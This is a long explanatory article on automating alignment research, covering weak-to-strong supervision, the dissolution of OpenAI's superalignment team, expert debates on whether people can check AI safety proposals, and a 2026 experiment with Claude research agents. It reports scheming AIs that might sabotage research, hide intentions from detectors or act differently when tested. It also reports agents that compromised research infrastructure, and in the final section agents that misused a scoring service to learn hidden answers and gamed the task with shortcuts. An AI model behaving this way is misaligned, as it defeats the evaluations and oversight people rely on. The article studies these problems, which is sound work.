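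The ordinary experiments may also have been too easy because the strong models' training text probably included similar questions with human answers. Nobody has written down the answers to superhuman questions. To test whether this mattered, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach newer vision models that had been trained only on unlabelled pictures. AlexNet classified 56.6% of pictures correctly, its best student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So the students' improvement over their teacher does not depend entirely on having seen human answers.

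The paper also explains how the technique fitted into the larger plan. The first machine able to automate alignment research, which the plan described as "roughly human-level", would probably already be superhuman in some important ways, so ordinary human feedback would not be enough to align it. Burns and colleagues assumed that a model fresh from its initial training would be highly intelligent but would have no long-term goals, and so no reason to deceive anyone. They also assumed that progress would be gradual enough to leave time for using moderately superhuman models before much more capable ones arrived. They did not think these assumptions were necessarily true and wanted people to test them.

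PGR outlived the team, and in 2026 it became the score in an experiment with automated researchers.

### What happened to the team

Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's departure. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported on 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year into its four-year plan. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm so that they would no longer work separately from everyone else.

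Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to the promised 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Most of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

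The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and the bulk at the end. The 20% was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips. The New Yorker, quoted in the newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, later reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. That figure is not directly comparable with the promised 20%, because the total may have grown. If OpenAI's compute had tripled since July 2023, for example, 2% of the new total would be 6% of the old one. The team would still have been far short of 20%, unless OpenAI had meant to deliver nearly all of the compute in the later years.

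The same passage reports that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him the commitment had never been realistic. A team member said most of the team's compute was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that the company would focus on rigorous testing and learning from experience with its systems. Kahn describes this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing those under development. That is a defensible way to make current products safer, but it does not replace a plan for machines that people cannot supervise. By late August, Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Wu, Burns and Bills among those who had also left, so all three people who wrote the 2022 plan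 had gone, as had both experiments' lead authors.

### The plan after the team

Leike took the idea to Anthropic, where his team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, partly with weak-to-strong methods. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the weak-to-strong paper, co-wrote *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, with Chen and Wen. Google DeepMind has adopted a similar plan. Carlsmith built his analysis of safe automation around Leike's minimal viable product, though he is much less confident than Leike was that people will succeed.

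OpenAI returned to automated research with a broader aim, now describing its goal as an AI researcher rather than an alignment researcher. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* recounts that in October 2025 Altman called it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level" AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

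OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was judging success by its own metrics. Even by those metrics, the agents still needed help. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents had done very little of the high-level planning.

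OpenAI wrote in a post that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is true, but the post gives no figure for how much of the agents' work went to safety, whereas in 2023 the company had at least committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment.

### Will companies use their AI labour for safety?

A machine that can do alignment research can usually also make AI more capable, since both involve writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Leike conceded in 2022 that a system close to his minimal viable product might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He thought that companies would automate machine learning research anyway, so working on an alignment version might not change the overall pace. That may excuse the people who build the alignment version, but a company under commercial pressure may still use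 it mostly for capabilities.

Making all researchers faster does not solve this. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on alignment. A dangerous system will take 1,800 researcher-years of work and a way to control it will take 300, so the company will finish the system in two years and the way to control it in three. If AI makes all the researchers ten times as productive, the system will take about ten weeks and the way to control it about sixteen, which is still too late and leaves people far less time to notice the problem. To finish both at the same time, the company would have to raise alignment's share of the labour from 10% to about 14%.

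That would be a small change in this invented case. AI labour makes such changes easy because a company can give its agents a new task overnight, without retraining them, and reverse the decision just as quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, in August 2026, the computing power used for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI commented that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

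Anthropic already has plentiful AI labour. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers research of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of this labour goes to alignment.

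METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. The worry that AI labour would speed up capabilities is therefore no longer hypothetical, although outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It is harder still to say whether alignment has sped up as much, because researchers have no agreed measure of progress on it.

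There is some evidence against this objection. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That rule bears directly on the objection because it gives safety researchers a chance to use the best available model first.

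So companies will sometimes give up speed for safety, even without an emergency, though so far they have given up little. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that six weeks without the main training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

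## The dispute over whether people can check a machine's safety proposals

A company that put all its AI labour into alignment would still have to decide which results to believe. In his 2022 plan, Leike assumed that people could do this, because judging alignment research should be easier than producing it. Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, are two of the best-known critics of that assumption. Yudkowsky thinks people cannot tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, and that a machine able to solve the problem would already be dangerous. Wentworth worries more that the people asking may not understand the problem well enough to notice a bad answer.

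### Plans that nobody can check in advance

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky argues that no plan from a superhuman AI could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before carrying it out. A machine that is better than people in some field will find options they would have missed, and its plan will rely on facts they don't know. The consequences also depend on how the rest of the world responds, which nobody can work out by inspecting the plan. He thinks people could foresee everything the machine would do only if it were much weaker than they are in that field.

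He compares such a plan to an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they had not discovered.

But they could build one and feel the air, and if it broke they could build another. So the argument is strongest for a plan that people can carry out only once. Much alignment research allows repeated attempts, because researchers can try a new training method on a small model first. But they would eventually have to rely on the method for a system too powerful to test safely, and then Yudkowsky's argument applies again.

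He also argues that training corrects an AI's beliefs much more reliably than its goals. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training on the real outcomes changes the belief. If its goals are wrong only in situations that nobody has tested, no prediction fails, so training doesn't correct them. Human approval is a poor substitute for real outcomes because raters make predictable errors, and the best way for an AI to predict their ratings is to learn those errors too.

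Yudkowsky pressed this point in February 2025 in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. He asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could be justified in trusting an AI to supply good ones. Suppose Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, is wrong to think AGI is decades away. It holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but the judges always give the prize to someone who says the danger is even smaller than the foundation believes. If the foundation trains an AI on the judges' decisions, the AI will learn to write that kind of essay. Yudkowsky said MIRI would have the same problem, since an AI trained to please MIRI would exploit the flaws in MIRI's judgement.

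### The client who cannot judge the expert

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) thinks that people who ask an AI for alignment research they could not do themselves would be in the position of a client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle.

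Even an honest expert may not be able to help. Wentworth imagines somebody asking GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has generated. A colleague examines the model's internal workings and finds only a prediction of what text usually follows such a question, with no attempt to deceive. Their boss decides that the answer is trustworthy, even though the model produced it without any assessment of the plan's results. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler than this one.

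The client may also choose the wrong expert. The programmer and essayist Paul Graham, whom Wentworth quotes, argued that American cars are ugly because managers with bad taste cannot recognise a good designer, so they cannot hire one. Similarly, reviewers who cannot recognise expert alignment research cannot reliably reward an AI for producing it.

People usually deal with early mistakes by trying again, but they have no reason to if they don't know that anything went wrong. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) describes this as the typical route to disaster. A company asks an early AI that isn't scheming how to align a superintelligence, gets work that looks fine at first glance, and builds the superintelligence.

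Wentworth advises people to learn more about aligning systems smarter than themselves. He expects partial knowledge to help, because someone who understands half the problem will catch more mistakes than someone who understands none of it. Asking a machine could save people years if a moderately well-informed reader can catch most of its mistakes, but they gain little if checking an answer takes nearly as much expertise as finding it.

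A reviewer writing beneath Wentworth's essay replies that people can generally understand ideas they could not have invented. Otherwise, someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and correct solutions would spread no better than wrong ones. The reviewer doubts that this is the case, but warns that a reckless company could ask its AI about alignment and then follow a reckless plan.

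### What reviewers' mistakes do to the odds

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 alignment proposals, of which 300 are sound. Reviewers pass 90% of the sound proposals and 20% of the flawed ones, which makes 270 sound and 140 flawed. The chance that a proposal is sound, given that it passed, is

270 / (270 + 140) ≈ 66%.

This is more than double the 30% they started with. Now suppose that training has shaped the proposals to please reviewers, so that 80% of the flawed ones pass. The reviewers pass the same 270 sound proposals, but with 560 flawed ones:

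270 / (270 + 560) ≈ 33%.

The reviewers do almost no better than if they had picked a proposal at random. They may not notice, because they still approve 90% of the sound work they see.

The result depends on how much more likely a sound proposal is to pass than a flawed one. It is 4.5 times as likely when 20% of flawed proposals pass, but only 1.125 times as likely when 80% pass. A further round of review, by people whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewers', would raise the share of passed proposals that are sound from 66% to about 90% in the first case, but only from 33% to about 35% in the second.

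Leike defended his assumption again in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), but he did not mean that reviewers would catch everything. In the forum discussion of his essay on the minimal viable product, he said that unaided people would probably sometimes accept a bad proposal. He relied on the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. He also pointed out that reviewers can be strict enough to reject some good proposals, because a company can use more computing power to get more. Out of the same 1,000 proposals, strict reviewers who passed 10% of the sound ones and 1% of the flawed ones would keep 30 sound and 7 flawed, so about 81% of what they passed would be sound.

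Stricter checking helps only if it makes flawed proposals fail more often. Critics in the same discussion doubted that it would, and gave a numerical example. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals after a month's study, and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. Even if five years of study cut the promising ones to 2¹⁵⁰, only about one in a quadrillion would be correct. A machine that picked one of them at random would almost certainly pick a flawed one.

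These invented numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. By the same count, every human proposal should be rejected, yet people do solve hard problems, because they try to find the right answer rather than picking at random from those that look right. The odds that a machine's proposal is right therefore depend on what training has selected for in the machine, and people need evidence about that.

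Evaluation can also require a lot of preparation. Designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, probably took much less work than the years of research that taught people which attacks a good cipher must resist. Nobody has yet proved that AES is secure. Recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one, but mainly for people who already know about those attacks.

### Where a checker settles the matter

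In mathematics, a program can do the reviewing. Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before, so mathematicians do not have to trust the machine that wrote it or judge how plausible it looks. In the arithmetic above, the pass rate for flawed work falls almost to zero, so nearly everything that passes is sound, even if training has rewarded the machine for pleasing people.

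People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one they meant to prove. This is much easier for a conjecture mathematicians have studied for decades than for a claim about alignment, because nobody knows how to write "this system will go on accepting correction" as a precise statement about a trained network.

Other parts of alignment research have tests instead of proofs. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike listed several areas where Anthropic could measure progress by January 2026. One measure is PGR, the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers. Another is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a separate model judges the result. For example, the agent may tell the model that it faces shutdown unless it harms people. Leike called automated auditing very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far. The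 table compares these tests with proof checking and with a question that has no checker.

| Question | What people can check it with | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does a theorem about agents follow from its assumptions? | A proof checker | Whether real networks satisfy the assumptions |
| Does a training method draw out more of a strong model's ability? | PGR, on questions with known answers | Whether it also works on questions without them |
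| Does a model misbehave less than the last one? | Automated audits | Whether it behaves the same outside the audits |
| Will a plan for aligning a superintelligence work? | No full test before people rely on it | Nearly everything |

Leike admitted that his team had made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks, although much of its scalable oversight work in 2025 focused on them. He counts automated alignment research as such a task, but he doesn't think this blocks the plan. He argues that people will be able to read what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment is their own field. Decisions that call for research taste, such as which idea to pursue, take up only a small part of researchers' time. A company could also let its agents try many ideas, pick out the interesting findings and repeat those experiments many times.

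People who can read the work may still misjudge it. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers disagree about which human work in the field is good, so people might not agree on whether an AI had reached the level of the best experts. Leike himself expects the current methods to work less well once people no longer understand what the models are doing on many tasks. He compares this to trying to raise a score on a test you can't look at and don't fully trust.

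### Carlsmith's "alignment MVP"

Carlsmith replied to these worries in detail in an April 2025 essay. He uses the term "alignment MVP", taken from Leike's "minimal viable product", for AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

Carlsmith used to ask how hard it would be to align a superintelligence with human labour alone, and now thinks this was the wrong question. An alignment MVP should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then use its help. They might also be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. This is a good reason to aim for the MVP first, but it does not show that people can build one. The MVP could be almost as hard to build as the superintelligence, which is roughly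 what Yudkowsky believes.

Carlsmith writes that even if people get an MVP, they may still fail because expert-level research is not enough to align a superintelligence, or because they give the work too little time or computing power. If they never get one, the reason may be that the AI lacked the ability. He doubts that this would last, because an AI able to escape human control could probably also do expert alignment research, and would eventually need to do it to align its own successors. A reader objected that a million fast-thinking AIs with the talents of a dictator might be better at seizing power than at research. Carlsmith agreed that this was possible but did not think it was the most important case.

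The essay focuses on AI that could do the research but does not do it safely. A scheming AI might sabotage the work or hold back its best ideas. An AI without hidden aims might have too few good examples to learn from, because the field is young, or its developers might skip the tedious work of adapting it to the research. People might also fail to evaluate its research. The AI could then learn to flatter their existing views or cheat on their tests, or people might not know what to make of its results.

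This last problem is more serious for some kinds of research than for others. Some work has a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text. Most science has no single score, but experiments or mathematics can expose a mistake. Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when people have neither kind of check at the time they need to judge it, and can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future, where experts rarely come to agree. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual insight, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because people could test its predictions.

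A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Other teams can repeat such an experiment at computer speed, and they can inspect the inside of a network more easily than neuroscientists can inspect a brain. But overall safety plans and arguments about which dangers to expect are largely conceptual. Carlsmith also classes the first papers on iterated amplification and debate as conceptual, although researchers have since tested both ideas.

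He assumes people will need more conceptual research to build a safe superintelligence, but he is cautiously optimistic that they can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, mainly by doing far more of the experimental work they already do.

### From experiments to conceptual questions

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using large amounts of it to find out when people can trust AI on conceptual questions. For example, a company could keep some recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then give the AI to physicists who cannot judge string theory themselves and see whether they can reach those results, for instance by having copies of the AI debate each other. The company knows the answers, so it can tell whether the method works. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them,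 and see whether AI assistance helps those people do better.

Other experiments would test how the AI's behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence of how it will do on level 3. Carlsmith suggests having automated agents run huge numbers of such tests and look for patterns.

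This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about the essay contest. The foundation could find out which kinds of assistance make its judges more accurate on questions with known answers, and then use them to judge essays about AGI. But it would have to assume that the two kinds of question are similar enough for the same assistance to work on both. Carlsmith concedes that known answers are hardest to find in fields like philosophy, which are the closest to conceptual alignment research. A scheming AI could also mislead people by behaving differently in the tests.

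In a reply to the essay, Wentworth objected that even ordinary science depends heavily on conceptual thinking. He had looked up how long it takes cells to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found figures of about 1 and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both figures, so someone had to think of an explanation for the difference. He thought one experiment had measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells, which can happen before they reabsorb it. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can test it.

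Wentworth replied that people can check an idea the AI offers but cannot check that it has left nothing out. A reader can usually see a missing step in an argument once the AI points to it, but if the AI reports that the argument is complete, the reader still doesn't know whether it missed something. This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's plan, because an argument that a system is safe depends on nobody having overlooked an important danger.

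Carlsmith responded that research on AI capabilities has much the same problem. A company that asks an AI for a better network design can measure the design it gets, but it still has to draw out the AI's best ideas, and it has strong commercial reasons to do so. He also cautioned that the company can try again after a failed training run, but may not get a second chance if it relies on a mistaken safety argument.

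### Clymer's chain of small steps

Clymer's plan for having AI do research that people can't yet do doesn't require people to recognise the right conclusions. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he imagines an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Copies of this AI create a simulation of six months' work, which leads to one of a year's work and eventually one of many decades' work. Each simulation has to deal with only a small change from the one before, so Clymer thinks its main concern would be whether the next one is only pretending to be faithful. Later in the discussion, he said more generally that people should check that an AI revises its views in response to evidence as the most reasonable humans would, then let it think for much longer than they could.

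Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer replied that the chain depends on trust, not control, since the last simulations would be fully able to disobey. Another critic doubted that several copies working for three months could match one working for six, because some thinking has to happen in sequence. Clymer agreed that the scheme was inefficient and said he had chosen it because it was simple to discuss. He expects people to train the first AI successors mostly on tasks with checkable answers, followed by some scalable oversight. Like Carlsmith's, his plan therefore depends on good behaviour on checkable tasks carrying over to the rest.

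Yudkowsky also thought the chain would fail at its first link. He said nobody could train an AI to simulate him successfully without its becoming dangerous, because a mind that capable starts "reflecting on itself and pulling itself together". Carlsmith discusses similar arguments and points out that they imply strong predictions about how much science people can do with AI that is not scheming. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first AI able to do expert research would resemble them, at least if it arrived soon. This only partly answers Yudkowsky, because Clymer's simulation would have to reproduce a person's thinking about minds, which much experimental research does not require.

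A critic in the discussion of Clymer's post asked what developers would do if they caught a simulation planning to behave well until it gets to create its successor, since training the AI not to have such thoughts may only teach it to hide them. MIRI had published the same warning from Yudkowsky in 2022. Another participant suggested using the detector only to reject finished models, and then training a new model by a different method. Training would then select far less for models that evade the detector. But developers who kept trying until a model passed could still end up with one whose scheming the detector had missed. Clymer accepted that this work requires constant suspicion of one's own results, and called preventing such pretence the main problem that humans need to solve.

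### Whether good behaviour continues outside the tests

In January 2026 Leike was not very worried about models suspecting that they were being tested. He reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had removed a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious, and that the final model was less suspicious and better behaved. His best guess was that such suspicion explained only a small part of the recent improvement in Anthropic's models.

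He added that he could not speak for other companies' models. Gibbs's report on Christiano's lectures that November was less reassuring, since it described AI systems that adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If models do this, good test results are weaker evidence of honesty.

Carlsmith hopes that looking inside the network could partly make up for people's inability to judge some of an AI's work. A tool that showed what the AI was trying to do would provide strong evidence about that work. But he adds that a scheming AI might be able to manipulate its internal states and so mislead the tool as well.

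If developers cannot rule out scheming, Carlsmith thinks they should first look for another plan, such as slowing down. Failing that, they could use the AI only for research that people can check very thoroughly, while guarding against anything else it might do. They would direct that research at detecting and preventing scheming. He wants this to be temporary, and he is more hopeful about getting experimental work from such an AI than conceptual work.

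## The April 2026 experiment on supervising a stronger model

In January 2026 Leike suggested that a company could let AI agents try many alignment ideas and follow up the interesting ones. Three months later Wen, Qiu, Leike and two colleagues published a trial of this, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine Claude agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI in 2023: how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supply the labels. The agents scored far higher than the researchers had with known methods, but they also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

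### The task and the agents

The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Anyone can download both models, and they are small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

The main task was chat preference, in which a model picks the better of two answers to a user's message. This resembles the reward-model test on which students had recovered so little of the gap in 2023. The other two tasks were judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct and whether a piece of code is correct.

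The score was again PGR, the share of the performance gap that a method closes. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 working in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that held none of the correct labels. The agents posted findings to a shared forum, saved their code where the others could use it, and sent predictions to a scoring service outside the sandboxes, which returned a PGR for them. They decided for themselves what to try and when to stop.

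Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR on chat preference was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. For example, if the weak model got 60% of the questions right and the fully supervised strong model 80%, these PGRs would mean 64.6% for the researchers and 79.4% for the agents.

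### An uneven contest

The researchers tuned methods from published papers and did not try to invent new ones. These methods included training only on the labels that the weak model was confident about, and training the strong model to write criticisms that help the weak one judge. The agents received working code for these methods and were free to come up with others. The 0.23 therefore measures how well published methods work with careful tuning, not what two good researchers could do in a week if they were free to invent their own. The researchers also had less time than the agents, since two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of what the agents had.

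The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so their best score could rise by chance. Suppose a method has a true PGR of 0.90, and its measured score varies randomly between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The best score in a hundred runs will typically be about 0.975, even though the method has not improved. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test data had in effect become validation data, which researchers use to choose between methods before the final test. They found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents just budgeted their submissions more carefully.

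Luck of this kind could raise a score from 0.90 to 0.97, but it could hardly account for the whole rise from 0.23, so the agents had found something that worked on this task.

### Nine vague hints

Before the main run, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague hint about where to start. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, mentions that one agent's hint was to use interpretability tools and another's was to change how much weight each training example received. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes another, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation", which names two broad approaches and leaves the details to the agent.

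Wen and colleagues also ran a team of nine agents without hints. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score than agents with hints, though still nearly three times the researchers' 0.23. Its agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

To measure the crowding, the researchers had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

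H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the agents working on family i. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0. If six work on one and three on another, it is about 0.92, and if all nine work on different families it is about 3.17. The entropy soon collapsed in the team without hints but held up in the team with them.

This makes sense because nine copies of Claude are likely to find the same idea promising, whereas nine people would differ in their education and prejudices. The hints supplied some of the missing variety. But the researchers compared only one team of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* later found no link between how widely agents explored and how well they scored.

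More detailed guidance hurt the agents' performance. In smaller trials during development, they did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning, writing code and running the full experiment. Without that sequence, they tended to run a small test of an idea's main assumption first. Giving them a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also worked badly, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, and agents committed to one were slower to drop it.

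### How to learn from an unreliable teacher

Wen and colleagues explain five of the agents' methods. The one that scored 0.97 is not among them.

| Method | What it does with the weak model's labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Truth probe with evolution strategy | Favours labels that match a signal inside the strong model, then adjusts the model until its answers are confident and do not depend on the order of the options | 0.93 |
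| EM posterior | Estimates how reliable each label is and corrects the doubtful ones | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the strong model's own way of grouping them | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Starts with the labels the weak model is surest of, then trains more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels of examples from which the strong model learns little | 0.62 |

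The EM posterior method is the easiest to follow in detail. Ordinary training treats every weak label as correct, but this method treats each label as evidence from a source that is reliable about some things and not others.

It begins by asking the strong model, before any training, which of two answers is better. It repeats the question with different wordings and with the answers in both orders. The average of the responses is the model's estimate, and the spread shows how stable that estimate is. Suppose that for one pair, A and B, the estimate is a 70% chance that A is better.

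Next, the method estimates how reliable the weak model is on examples like this one, based on how confident each model is and whether they agree. There are no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the error rates that make the weak model's labels most likely, given the strong model's predictions. Suppose it estimates that on such examples the weak model picks B 90% of the time when B is better, and 20% of the time when A is better.

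The weak model has picked B. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is better is now

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%,

so the weak model's testimony has outweighed the strong model's first opinion. On another example the weak model might be little better than a coin toss, picking B 55% of the time when B is better and 45% of the time when A is. The same sum then gives B only about 34%, and the method overrules the label.

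The strong model trains on these corrected probabilities instead of the original labels. This should make it more accurate, so the method uses its new predictions to re-estimate the weak model's reliability, corrects the labels again and repeats the training. It does this twice. Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximisation, hence "EM". After training, the strong model answers questions without the weak model's help.

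A statistician could follow all of this, and Wen and colleagues say that the agents' methods remain understandable to people, though they describe certain ideas as "alien", giving overlap density as the example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already proposed a measure of that name for the same problem. It counts the training examples that contain both an easy pattern, which a weak model can learn, and a hard one, which only a stronger model can learn. Epiplexity comes from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026), where it means roughly how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data. The agents turned it into a simple measure of how far the strong model's error on an example falls during training.

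So the agents adapted and combined published ideas, as most human researchers do. They deserve credit for making several approaches work that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. But "alien" overstates how new their ideas were, which matters to anyone hoping that machines will supply the missing idea in alignment.

### Moving the methods to mathematics and code

A method tuned on chat preference for 800 hours might work only on that task, so the researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on the mathematics and code tasks. They allowed changes to settings, such as the training speed, but not to the methods themselves.

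The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Even the 0.47 was twice the best score from the researchers' tuned methods. The 0.94 is in some ways better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not spent days selecting lucky runs on these tasks.

The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than nothing on code. It relied heavily on the judgments the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. Someone who had seen only the chat and mathematics results would have had good reason to recommend the method.

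Both transfer tests used the same pair of small models, so they show that a method can carry over to a new subject but not that it would work on a larger model. The researchers warn that ideas found on small models might not carry over to large ones. In their runs, approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough to benefit. Those approaches might work on a more capable model, but agents that do all their experiments on small models would have learned to avoid them.

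### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a set of preferences about how helpful chat answers were. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the range of random variation.

Reports of this trial have made it sound more conclusive than it was. Wen and colleagues say it used EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the small models. They do not report trying the method that scored 0.97, so we don't know how that method would have done. Yet Anthropic's shorter account says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this, adding that the results "vanished in production".

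Their explanation fits how EM posterior works. The method can correct a label only if the strong model clearly favors the other answer, and Sonnet 4's initial predictions on this data were not confident enough. Suppose the strong model in the earlier example had given A and B a 50% chance each. The weak model's choice of B would then have raised B to 82% if the weak model was reliable and to 55% if it was not. B stays ahead in both cases, so the method would never change a label and would only assign lower confidence to some labels than to others.

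Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They made it choose between two answers in a single word and did not try letting it reason first. This explanation is plausible and easy to test, but nobody had yet tested it. As of April, no method from these agents had improved a model of the kind Anthropic sells.

### Cheating at research on supervision

The researchers had tried hard to make the tasks difficult to cheat on. In the code task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not score well just by assuming that solutions to hard problems were wrong. They also took the solutions from several language models, so that one model's style would not reveal which solutions were correct.

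The agents found other shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it. In the code task, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those models tended to be right. They also ran the programs to see whether they worked. The experiment was about learning from an unreliable teacher, and running the programs made the teacher's labels irrelevant. The strong model stands in for a superhuman machine, whose work people may not be able to check by running a program.

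Some agents tried to raise their scores more directly. They trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that happened to score highest, and built the next round on it. They also misused the scoring service to learn some of the hidden answers. Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, and that they do not invalidate the results.

That is probably right about the main result. The researchers used chat preference for the contest because it was the hardest of the three tasks to cheat at, and the high score on mathematics came from a method developed elsewhere. But it is hard to be sure they caught everything, since they had foreseen none of these tricks and the agents found new gaps when they closed one.

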